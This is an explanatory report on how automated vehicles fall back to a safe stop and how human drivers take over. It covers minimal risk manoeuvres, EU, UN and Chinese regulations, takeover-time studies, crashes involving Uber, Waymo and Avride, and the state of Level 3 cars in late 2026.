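In *Automated vehicles: Challenging transition from Minimal Risk Condition*, Kröger and Brettin (2026), engineers at universities in Zurich and Braunschweig, list nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre. They consider only privately owned cars and sort the reasons into three groups.

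| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble inside the ODD | 17 | A crash, a failed sensor, a software error, a lost radio link, flash ice, flooding, roadworks |
| The edge of the ODD | 4 | Sensors that no longer give reliable information, wrong signs or markings, a driver who does not take over at the boundary |
| Events the design did not consider | 6 | A hazard more severe than the design values, a combination of events nobody imagined, passengers who behave wrongly |

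The list comes from published sources and the researchers' own experience, and they don't claim it is complete. Some entries require a stop only in severe cases, since a car can often drive around an object or slow down for rain. The grouping also depends on which conditions the maker designed the car for. Heavy rain counts as a problem inside the ODD if the car is designed to drive in it, and as the edge of the ODD otherwise.

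The last group is the hardest to handle because engineers cannot write a specific test for an event they never considered. The car has to react to symptoms instead, such as conflicting sensor readings or a planner that finds no safe trajectory.

European Union law requires the manoeuvre for some of these reasons. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of vehicles that drive without supervision. Its original text, since amended, requires the ADS to perform the manoeuvre when it reaches the edge of its ODD or when a fault prevents it from driving, and to aim to do so after a crash. Passengers must also have a way to request the manoeuvre. Pulling over after a crash can itself cause harm, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023.

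A fault that does not significantly weaken the ADS requires only a safe response. A car that loses one of several overlapping cameras might slow down and finish its trip. The ADS must also be able to anticipate leaving its ODD, so that it has time to find a good place to stop before the rain gets too heavy or the mapped area ends.

### The manoeuvre, step by step

Suppose the main computer fails in a car travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway, and a backup computer takes over. Under the EU regulation, the manoeuvre would go roughly like this:

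1. **Detect.** The ADS diagnoses the fault and judges whether it can still perform the whole driving task.
2. **Choose a stopping place.** It looks for the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. If the fault affects the brakes or steering, it has to plan around whatever performance remains.
3. **Signal.** It tells the passengers that it intends to stop and warns other road users, for example with the hazard lights.
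4. **Slow down.** It aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s², a little over half the deceleration of a firm stop on a dry road. It may brake harder after a severe failure.
5. **Stop.** The car comes to a complete standstill.
6. **Secure the vehicle.** Automatic doors unlock in an emergency once it is safe, and passengers must be able to get out. Draft UN guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises, also expects the car to apply its parking brake.
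7. **Call for help.** The ADS alerts an operator on board or elsewhere, if its design includes one. It also records when and where the manoeuvre began and ended.

A remote operator may already be watching while the car is still moving, because the automated driving system must report a major failure as soon as it detects one.

A car braking from 100 km/h at 4 m/s² stops in about 7 seconds and 97 m. If the nearest hard shoulder begins 300 m ahead, the car first has to drive about 200 m at 100 km/h, so it stops after about 14 seconds. Using the shoulder, which is the better stopping place, therefore doubles how long the backup computer, brakes and steering have to keep working.

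### In the lane, on the shoulder or further on

ISO 23793-1, an international standard published in 2024, distinguishes stopping in the lane from stopping on the shoulder, according to Kröger and Brettin. A draft second part sets minimum requirements and tests for shoulder stops. A damaged car may also be able to keep driving with reduced capability, which engineers call limping.

| Option | What must still work | Advantage | Danger |
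|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Braking and lane keeping | Ends the driving soonest | Traffic from behind may hit the car |
| Stop on the shoulder | Steering, and a view of traffic beside and behind | Takes the car out of moving traffic | The lane change may fail, or the shoulder may be missing or blocked |
| Drive on with reduced capability | The whole driving task, within tighter limits | Can reach an exit, car park or garage | The fault may get worse on the way |

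A car that can only brake in a straight line cannot choose among these. China's new mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, requires a Level 3 ADS to be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre if the fallback user fails to take over, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

Limping needs limits of its own. Kröger and Brettin point to earlier proposals for a restricted ODD, a smaller set of conditions in which a damaged car may still drive. The stopping-distance formula gives one such limit. Suppose a fault leaves the car able to see only 60 m ahead. With a delay of 1 s and braking at 4 m/s², it must satisfy:

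v·1 + v²/(2·4) ≤ 60

This gives a top speed of about 18 m/s, or 65 km/h. The car could continue through a town at its normal speed. On a motorway it would have to drive far slower than the traffic around it, which would create a different danger.

### Why a stopped car may still be in danger

How dangerous a minimal risk condition is depends largely on how fast other traffic is moving. Take a driver who approaches a car stopped in the lane, reacts in 1.5 s and brakes at 7 m/s²:

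| | Motorway lane, 110 km/h | City street, 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance the driver needs to stop | 113 m | 35 m |
| Impact speed if the driver notices from 80 m | 77 km/h | No impact |
| Impact speed if the driver notices from 30 m | 110 km/h | 29 km/h |

A driver might notice a stopped car late if the vehicle in front hides it and then swerves around it. Kröger and Brettin add that people are more used to seeing stopped vehicles in towns, so they may react sooner there. Even so, Kröger and Brettin advise moving the car out of a city lane if it is safe to do so. On a motorway, they see a strong reason to get the car moving again or onto the shoulder.

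The danger also grows with time. If 1,500 vehicles an hour use a motorway lane, a car that blocks it for ten minutes forces 250 drivers to brake or change lanes. A stop that is tolerable at first can become dangerous when traffic picks up or it gets dark. Kröger and Brettin cite earlier researchers who judge stops by how often they happen, how risky the position is and how easily someone can resolve them. By this standard, a maker has to test more than the braking to show that its fallback is safe.

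### Why the UN rules say "mitigated" risk

UN Regulation 185, which countries adopted in June 2026 as the first general UN regulation on automated driving systems, uses the term "mitigated risk condition". A month earlier, drafters were still replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one of its annexes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

The likely reason for the new term is that it is a weaker claim. "Minimal" suggests that the car has found the lowest risk available, which would be hard to prove for any particular stop, whereas "mitigated" means only that stopping has reduced the risk. This explanation is consistent with the draft guidance on the regulation, which explains that the rules set out when a car must reach this condition but not how, or where it must end up. The possible results range from stopping in the lane to stopping in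 the nearest parking space.

This flexibility lets a car respond to its circumstances, but makes it harder to count a poor stop as a failure. When the regulation was a draft, SAE International noted that makers would have to report a car that failed to reach the condition, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place. The text did not define an unsafe place, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A car stopped in a live motorway lane could therefore satisfy the rule. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026, four months after the regulation was adopted, a British paper still listed the definition and the duties that follow a stop among its open questions.

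### Driverless trucks on the shoulder

A truck has less room for error on the shoulder than a car. In the United States, a truck can be 2.6 m wide and a motorway shoulder is typically about 3 m wide, so a truck that wide stands within half a metre of moving traffic even when perfectly placed.

US federal rules require the driver of a stopped truck to set out warning triangles or flares within ten minutes. On a divided highway, the furthest one goes about 60 m behind the truck. A driverless truck has nobody to do this, so a US exemption permits warning beacons mounted on the cab instead.

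Beacons can start flashing at once, and nobody has to walk along a motorway to place them. A triangle needs no electricity, and because it stands some distance behind the truck, it gives a driver at 110 km/h about 2 seconds' warning before reaching the truck. Because a beacon is on the truck itself, it has to be visible from far away, including past the trailer, and its power supply has to survive the fault that stopped the truck.

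A sudden storm or a shared software fault could stop many trucks in a fleet on the same stretch of road at about the same time. Kröger and Brettin note that the shoulder may not have acceptable space for several vehicles.

### How does a car leave a stop?

Under the EU regulation, a car may leave its minimal risk condition only after a check confirms that the cause has gone. The ADS, a human operator or both can perform this check. A car that stopped because of heavy rain could therefore test its sensors, confirm that the rain had eased and drive off without human involvement. ISO 23793-1 is stricter because, according to Kröger and Brettin, it always requires human interaction with the system before the car resumes its trip.

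A self-check is quick, which matters when the car is blocking a lane and remote staff are busy. It is less reliable at catching faults that come and go, such as a loose connector that may work while the car is stationary and fail again at speed. A person can judge whether the car's explanation makes sense and whether the surroundings are safe, but remote operators rely mainly on data from the same car, so they add an independent check only if they also have other information, such as a weather report or a report from a technician at the scene.

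The rules also differ on who may move a car that is still faulty:

- Under the EU regulation, an operator may ask the ADS to creep to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. A person standing within 10 m may also steer the car with a remote control.
- In Germany, the operator reviews manoeuvres that the ADS proposes, and can suggest another if the car asks for one.
- In Switzerland, if the ADS cannot move the car, only a driver who is physically there may do so.

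At 6 km/h, a car needs 30 seconds to cover 50 m, which is reasonable for clearing a city junction but dangerously slow for crossing a motorway lane. The Swiss rule avoids the risks of moving a damaged car remotely, but the car may have to stay where it is until someone arrives.

Even a working car may be better off staying on a motorway shoulder. If it has to accelerate in the traffic lane, it needs about 14 seconds and 193 m to reach 100 km/h at 2 m/s². A vehicle approaching at 110 km/h covers 425 m in that time, so the car needs a gap of more than 230 m behind it. Kröger and Brettin accept that an operator may leave a working car on the shoulder for this reason.

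They find little guidance for the cases in between. The European rules they reviewed contain nothing specific about removing a car whose fault persists, and do not cover what to do with a car that has lost only a backup. Another British paper from October 2026 points out that UN Regulation 185 has no provisions for reactivating the ADS after a fault clears.

Kröger and Brettin held two workshops with up to eight specialists to explore what operators would face. The group started from each of five triggers, including a failed power supply, and worked through yes-or-no questions about what might happen next. In most cases, the car could begin the stopping manoeuvre and complete it safely. In some, it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design. Many sequences ended with the car temporarily returning to traffic to reduce the risk, in some cases with a partly defective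 automated driving system.

The exercise shows how many decisions follow a stop, but not how often each arises, because the specialists gave no probabilities with their answers. A different group might also have imagined other sequences.

### When staying and moving are both unacceptable

Sometimes the operator has no good option. Suppose a car with a steering fault has stopped in the middle lane of a motorway. If it stays, someone may hit it. If the operator sends it towards the shoulder, it could swerve into the faster lane, or the connection could drop halfway and leave it in a worse position. Its movement could also confuse drivers who expect it to stay still.

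The choice depends partly on how long the car would otherwise wait. Let s be the risk per minute in its present position, s′ the risk per minute on the shoulder, T the minutes until a recovery crew arrives, and m the risk of the move itself. Then:

risk of staying = s·T

risk of moving = m + s′·T

Moving is the safer choice if m is less than (s − s′)·T. With invented values of s = 5, s′ = 1 and m = 60, the risk over a 10-minute wait is 50 for staying and 70 for moving, so the car should stay. Over 20 minutes, the risks are 100 and 80, so it should move. If society accepts a risk of no more than 40, all four risks are too high, and the operator can only choose the lower one in each case. A real operator would have to decide without reliable values for any of these quantities. Kröger and Brettin warn that the decision could also raise legal problems.

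Kröger and Brettin's main suggestion is that a car should not drive on a road, even if it is capable of doing so, unless it can also reach an acceptable place to stop there. This would make fallback part of the operational design domain (ODD), much as Brettin and colleagues proposed for remote operation. It would also shrink the ODD. Applied strictly, the rule could exclude bridges, tunnels and motorways without a shoulder, even though human drivers use them every day and also break down there. Kröger and Brettin's alternative is to let the car continue a little further to a better place if the fault leaves enough time.

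### Floodwater in San Antonio and Atlanta

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, approached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but kept going. Waymo reported this to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car away, but nobody was hurt, according to The Washington Times (2026).

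The weather was the first reason for fallback. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area that day. Waymo could have treated such a warning as a limit of the operational design domain (ODD) and kept its cars off fast roads that were likely to flood.

The second reason was the water itself. At 64 km/h, a car braking at 4 m/s² needs about 40 m to stop, plus the distance it travels before the brakes act. If it detects the flood from further away than this total distance, it can stop on dry road, and a remote assistant can help it turn back.

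In San Antonio the car detected the danger but responded wrongly, so better sensors alone would not have helped. In the missed lane closures, by contrast, Waymo's software did not recognise the hazard. The San Antonio event was also foreseeable, since Kröger and Brettin's list includes flooding.

Waymo left the cause of the defect blank in its filing. The software may have had to balance the danger of driving into deep water against the danger of stopping. Much standing water is shallow enough to drive through, and stopping for every puddle on a fast road would risk rear-end collisions. This explanation is consistent with Waymo's description, which limits the defect to higher-speed roads. Still, when a car cannot determine the water's depth, a cautious check like the one Or proposes would assume the worst plausible depth and reject the plan to continue.

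Waymo restricted its cars' operations the same day and decided four days later to recall 3,791 driving systems. The interim remedy used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads with a high risk of flooding. This narrowed the ODD but did not change how a car would respond if it reached a flood anyway. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied the final remedy and required an amended report.

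The weakness of the interim remedy became clear within weeks, when online videos showed two Waymo cars stopping in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm. The company suspended its service in six cities in Texas, Georgia and Tennessee, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* (2026). The software may have stopped the cars where waiting could make things worse, or the water may have disabled them before the fallback took effect.

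Waymo's construction-zone recall in June also began with restrictions, in that case on freeway driving, but its final remedy changed the cars' behaviour too. The new software slows a car down when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*. The equivalent for floods would be to stop the car before it enters water that may be too deep.

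## Can a person in the driving seat take over in time?

Most people can take hold of the wheel within a few seconds of a warning. Understanding the traffic well enough to drive safely can take longer, and someone who gets no warning may not react at all. The rules for Level 3 cars therefore give the fallback user time to respond and require the car to keep driving in the meantime.

UN Regulation 157 sets out this handover in the most detail. It covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original text allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. The version with the 01 series of amendments, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows up to 130 km/h. Above 60 km/h, the car must be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

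### A transition demand, second by second

Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h while the fallback user reads email on the built-in screen. The car detects bad weather that it cannot handle and issues a transition demand. If the user never responds, events unfold like this:

| Time | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual warning, adds a sound or vibration, and shuts off the email | 0 m |
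| By 4 s | Escalates the warning, which must now include vibration or another physical signal | 144 m |
| From 10 s | Begins the minimal risk manoeuvre and turns on the hazard lights | 361 m |
| About 19 s | Comes to a standstill, if it begins at 10 s and brakes at 4 m/s² | 524 m |

The car must normally wait at least 10 seconds before starting the manoeuvre, and the regulation sets no maximum wait. The 4 m/s² limit is an aim, so the car may brake harder for a very short time, for instance as a jolt to get the user's attention, or after a severe failure. A severe failure also removes the 10-second wait, so a car that loses an essential control unit may begin the manoeuvre at once.

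These values come from the version in force since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) summarises four later supplements, and none of the summaries mentions a change to the timings. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposed fifth supplement that would exempt systems already approved under the new general regulation on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that another supplement, on cars that cross from one territory into another, goes to a vote in March 2027.

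For a foreseeable event, such as reaching its motorway exit, the regulation requires the car to issue the demand early enough to stop before the exit even if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, that is at least 524 m before the exit, based on the figures in the table. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or a fallen load, the car only has to issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem, which may be much less than 524 m away.

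The user therefore doesn't always have 10 seconds of clear road. If a stopped lorry blocks the lane 150 m ahead, the car has to brake without waiting for anyone to take the wheel. The regulation requires the system to keep operating during the demand and to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it may operate, so a Level 3 car that depended on a quick human reaction would break the rule.

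### How does the car judge whether someone is available?

A transition demand is useless if the fallback user is asleep or in the back seat, so the car has to monitor that person throughout the trip. If the user leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car issues a transition demand.

Checking whether someone in the seat could drive is harder. The United Nations text requires at least two separate signs of availability within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, open eyes, a conscious movement of the head or body, or an input to the driving controls. If the car cannot confirm two signs, it gives a distinctive warning at once. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a transition demand.

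In the slowest case these limits allow, a person loses consciousness just after the car has confirmed two signs. The car could take 30 seconds to detect this, warn for 15 seconds, and wait another 10 before it begins to stop. At 130 km/h it would travel about 2 km in those 55 seconds. A good system would react sooner, since the car is allowed to treat the person as unavailable at any time.

Availability is deliberately a low standard. Someone absorbed in a film can still blink and move their head normally, and Level 3 is meant to let people do things like watch films.

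China's pilot programme has similar limits. Users may look away from the road briefly but may not close their eyes for long, leave the seat or unfasten the belt, according to People's Daily Online's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*. China's new mandatory standard will require Level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver is ready to take over, as Qazinform's *China releases safety standards for autonomous vehicles* reports.

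### Telling a takeover from an accidental touch

The car must not hand over control when a sleeping passenger's arm falls on the wheel, but it must also not resist a driver who has seen a danger. Regulation 157 deals with this by combining several signals.

| What the person does | How the car responds |
|---|---|
| Presses the off switch deliberately, with control of the steering | Switches the system off |
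| Holds the wheel and steers firmly enough | Switches the system off |
| Holds the wheel and brakes harder than the system | Switches the system off |
| Presses the brake firmly without holding the wheel | Slows down, keeps steering and issues a transition demand |
| Operates the indicator deliberately | Issues a transition demand |
| Takes hold of the wheel during a transition demand, looking at the road | Switches the system off |
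| Knocks the wheel lightly | Carries on |

The off switch might need a double press or a long one to prevent accidental use. The steering threshold combines force with duration and must vary with factors that include the driver's attention. For example, a maker could require a longer pull from someone looking at a phone. The regulation leaves the exact values to the maker, who must justify them to the organisation that tests the car.

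During a transition demand, the car must confirm that the person is attentive, as well as holding the wheel, before handing over control. It may treat them as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road, checking the mirrors, or facing towards the driving task. This test is stricter than the one for availability, but it still measures where a person looks rather than what they have understood.

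The car may also weaken or suppress a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision. If a user wakes with a start and pulls the wheel towards a car in the next lane, suppressing that movement could prevent a crash. But if the sensors have mistaken a shadow for a car, the same function could resist a correct swerve, so its value depends on how well the car perceives its surroundings.

When the Level 3 system switches off, it must not hand over to a Level 2 system that keeps steering or controlling speed. Otherwise, the driver could think they had full control while the car was still doing part of the driving, or expect help that had already ended. The car may continue steering support only while gradually reducing it as the driver gets used to the wheel. Emergency functions such as automatic braking stay on.

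### How long do people take to respond?

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the first deliberate action. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) counts braking, steering or pressing a button as that action, even if the person is not driving well.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, is the largest synthesis, combining 129 studies. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Individual drivers vary more than these averages do. Conditions with longer average times also had more variation between drivers.

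People took longer to take over when they were holding a phone or tablet. They were quicker when the situation was urgent, when the warning included sound or vibration, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Handheld devices are a gap in Regulation 157, which requires the car to shut off its own screens but can't make a person put down a phone.

Three simulator experiments show the effects of time, traffic and other tasks more directly. In *"Take over!"*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave drivers 5 or 7 seconds to take over before they reached an obstacle. In *Taking Over Control From Highly Automated Vehicles in Complex Traffic Situations*, Gold, Körber and colleagues (2016) varied the traffic and asked some drivers to play a guessing game by phone. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied non-urgent takeover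 requests, both when drivers were reading and when they were not.

| Experiment | Drivers | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, Damböck and colleagues | 32 | 5 or 7 s before an obstacle | With less time, drivers acted sooner but took over less well |
| Gold, Körber and colleagues | 72 | 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per km; a hands-free phone game | Traffic led to slower takeovers and more collisions; the game did not change takeover time |
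| Eriksson and Stanton | 26 | Reading or no secondary task | Median 6.1 s when reading, 4.6 s without; ranges 3.2 to 21.0 s and 2.0 to 25.7 s |

The low average in the meta-analysis therefore partly reflects how much time researchers allowed. A person with 5 seconds before a crash has to act in that time, even if they haven't checked the mirrors. Without that pressure, some of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers took more than twice the 10 seconds in Regulation 157. They might have hurried if a warning had escalated after 4 seconds, so these results do not show how many would miss a real deadline.

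Even a few slow responders matter in a large fleet. If 2% of users took more than 10 seconds to respond, 100,000 transition demands a day could lead to 2,000 cars beginning to stop in traffic. A longer wait would reduce that number, but the car would have to drive for longer in conditions it was about to leave or could no longer handle. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) explores adapting the time to the situation instead.

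### Hands on the wheel, eyes on the road, and still a crash

A takeover has a physical part and a mental part. The physical part is fairly predictable. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, cites research in which the time people needed to get ready to use the controls varied little between scenarios.

Understanding the traffic takes longer and varies more. For *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. Participants then placed the cars they had seen on a plan of the road and estimated their relative speeds. They placed cars more accurately as clip length increased, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, but their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

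A driver needs both kinds of knowledge to change lanes, since a gap that looks large may be closing quickly. By this measure, someone who takes the wheel after 3 seconds could be ready to brake in lane but not to merge. The participants watched a screen and had no mirrors to check or car to steer, so the exact times may differ on a real road.

Even drivers who can see the danger may not act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues put drivers on a test track in a car with highly reliable automation that they had to supervise. After about 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, and the researchers had explained the system's limits. Yet 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to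 avoid it.

Drivers in this experiment were supervising the car and got no warning, so the crash rate does not apply to Level 3. But the result is evidence that a camera and a steering sensor cannot prove that a person is ready to intervene. United Nations rules for Level 3 avoid part of this problem because the car issues an explicit demand to take over, but they also use gaze as evidence of attention.

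Most takeover research has taken place in simulators, where nobody can get hurt and participants usually expect something to happen. Drivers might react more slowly to a surprise late in a real commute, or they might react faster because of the real danger and the feel of a moving car. *Transition to manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared 12 Tesla drivers on public roads with simulator drivers and found similar patterns in their takeover times. Twelve people are too few to reveal rare failures, and researchers can't create dangerous failures on a public road.

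### Why supervision gets worse as automation improves

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem of human takeover in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate. The operator gets less practice at the task but has to take over when conditions are unusually difficult. Bainbridge also pointed out that people monitor poorly when almost nothing happens.

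Experiments on vigilance support her last point. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) reports a similar decline in a simulator study of 40-minute drives. As the drive went on, people detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly.

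Trust, like boredom, makes drivers less attentive. When they rarely see the car make a mistake, they relax, just as they come to approve lane changes out of habit. But the car's good record is weak evidence of how it will perform in a situation it has never handled.

Partial automation is difficult to improve safely because drivers get worse at catching failures as failures become rarer. The car and driver together become safer only if the drop in failures outweighs the driver's growing tendency to miss them.

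A crash in China shows the danger at Level 2. In October 2025, a Changan Qiyuan A07 with driver assistance on hit a broken-down semi-trailer on an expressway in Jiangxi Province, killing a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that investigators gave overreliance and distraction as the main causes. These explain why the driver didn't take over in time, but the crash also happened because the car failed to detect the trailer.

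### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The ADS was on, and Uber employed the person in the driving seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

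| Time from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s before | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s before | The software switches between classifications, including "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 s before | It recognises that a collision is imminent but holds back its braking for a second |
| About 1 s before | The operator looks up at the road |
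| 0.2 s before | The car sounds an alert and begins to slow |
| 0.02 s before | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0.7 s after | The operator brakes |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was crossing into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep the car from reacting violently to false alarms. It had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while the test system was on. In both cases, Uber relied on the operator to respond to a real emergency.

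The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone and had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip. The NTSB identified her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

The investigators also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and the lack of an adequate way to deal with complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one several months earlier. A camera faced the operator, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Uber was thus relying on the operator to stay vigilant without measuring whether this happened, although it had been known for decades that vigilance declines in such work.

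The alert reached the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact, when even a driver already holding the wheel could have done very little.

### Avride's crashes with a person in the driving seat

A more recent case suggests that putting a trained person in the car does not ensure a timely takeover. On 6 May 2026, US regulators opened an investigation into Avride, which offers driverless-taxi technology through Uber's app. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, Texas, with property damage and one alleged minor injury. In each crash, the automated driving system was driving and an operator was in the driver's seat. The investigation covers an estimated 200 vehicles.

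Videos of crashes involving Avride's self-driving taxis show the cars moving into the path of vehicles in the next lane, failing to brake for slow or stopped traffic, and hitting objects that partly blocked the lane. In one crash, in Dallas in December 2025, a car hit the door of a parked truck. Only one of the crash reports mentions the safety monitor trying to intervene, according to KERA News' *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (2026).

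The other 15 operators were not necessarily distracted. A report may omit a late attempt to take over, and the regulator's summary doesn't cover interventions. The Autopian's *This autonomous vehicle firm is being investigated for crashes* suggests that operators may have missed the errors or noticed them too late, but labels this as speculation.

Some of the errors would have left an alert operator little time. If a car moves sideways at 0.7 m/s towards a vehicle 1 m away, they touch after about 1.4 seconds. In that time, the operator has to notice the movement, decide that the car won't correct itself, and steer back. A test driver who intervened at every small deviation would be safer but would learn less about what the system could do, so test drivers have a reason to wait.

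Crash reports also leave out the crashes that operators prevented. Sixteen failures could be a large or very small share of the dangerous situations, so nobody can calculate how reliable Avride's operators are without knowing how many successful interventions it has recorded. EVwire's *Avride faces NHTSA probe after 16 robotaxi crashes* reports that Avride says it has already updated its fleet in response to the crashes. A software update could reduce the number of dangerous situations without making the operators any better at handling them.

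### Should carmakers skip Level 3?

Supporters of Level 3 can accept all this evidence about supervision, because a Level 3 user does not have to supervise the car. The car drives only within set limits and gives the user a set time to take over, so the user only needs to notice a loud, escalating signal. People do this far more reliably than they watch for a rare hazard. In many legal systems, this clear division of tasks also supports limits on the user's liability while the ADS is driving.

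Critics reply that responsibility is no longer clearly divided at the handover. The Taiwanese news report *自駕安全 陸公布強制國家標準…明年7月上路* (聯合新聞網) describes how hard it is to separate the car's responsibility from the person's. It adds that He Xiaopeng, head of the Chinese carmaker XPeng, has spoken of skipping Level 3 and going straight to Level 4, although XPeng has a permit to test Level 3.

Waymo made a similar choice years earlier. John Krafcik, then its chief executive, said in 2017 that the company had filmed people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones during earlier tests of a system that still needed a driver. Waymo stopped developing features that required a driver to take over. These tests are better evidence against asking people to supervise the system than against asking them to take over within a set time, since Level 3 permits some of the same behaviour.

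There is also an engineering argument for skipping Level 3. A Level 3 car has to keep working after a failure for at least as long as the user needs to respond, so it needs much of the same backup hardware as a Level 4 car. AFPBB News' *中国の自動運転技術の商業化応用に向けた決定的な一歩* describes two Chinese examples. BAIC's Arcfox Alpha S has 34 sensors, including three lidars. Changan's car has backups in seven areas, including power, braking and steering. Once a maker has paid for this equipment, it may prefer to build a car that never needs a person to take over.

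That argument works better for robotaxis than for private cars. Someone who wants to read in a traffic jam and then drive along a country road needs a car that people can also drive, and a maker can offer one without automating driving on country roads. Making a car stop safely on a motorway is also easier than making it complete every journey. When a person takes over from a Level 3 car, they can continue the journey, whereas a Level 4 car would need better software or remote staff to do so without them.

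The case for Level 3 is therefore strongest where the car can cope for long enough to stop safely if the user does not respond to a takeover request. A slow response may then lead to an inconvenient and sometimes risky stop, but the car does not depend on the user taking over within seconds. If the car cannot cope, its safety depends on the slowest users, and the takeover experiments offer little support for such a design. It remains unclear whether enough people will pay for Level 3 when it works only in a small range of conditions.

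### Which Level 3 cars are on sale in late 2026?

The two German makers that led the market have withdrawn Level 3 from their new flagship models. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot worked at up to 95 km/h in Germany. In the United States, it worked only in clear daylight on certain motorways in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), and cost $2,500 a year plus the hardware. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that the company left it out of the refreshed S-Class. Mercedes had also ended its contract with Luminar, which supplied the lidar.

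BMW's Personal Pilot L3 worked only up to 60 km/h on motorways and cost €6,000, according to TechRider's *De ce renunță BMW și Mercedes la Nivelul 3 de conducere autonomă*. BMW dropped it from the revised 7 Series. In November 2026, the company cited weak demand but said development continued, according to Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026). Interia's *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu* reports that Mercedes expects a new generation of its own system in a few years. Stellantis has shelved a Level 3 system it never released, according to 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026).

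China is slowly moving in the other direction. In December 2025, its industry ministry conditionally approved two Level 3 models, one from BAIC and one from Changan. The BAIC car may drive itself at up to 80 km/h on designated roads in Beijing, and the Changan car at up to 50 km/h in congestion in Chongqing. A Changan executive told AFPBB News in February 2026 that ordinary consumers could not buy them but could book a ride through an app. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that BAIC's pilot fleet had covered more than 150,000 km by 16 October. 联合早报's *中国工信部司长：自动驾驶即将进入商业化推广阶段* (2026) reports that a second round of approvals was under way that month.

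| Maker | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | Withdrawn from the new S-Class; next generation planned |
| BMW | Withdrawn from the revised 7 Series; development continues |
| BAIC and Changan | Approved for pilot fleets on designated roads |
| Volkswagen | Testing in Hefei, China; deliveries planned for 2027 |
| General Motors | Planned for the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ |

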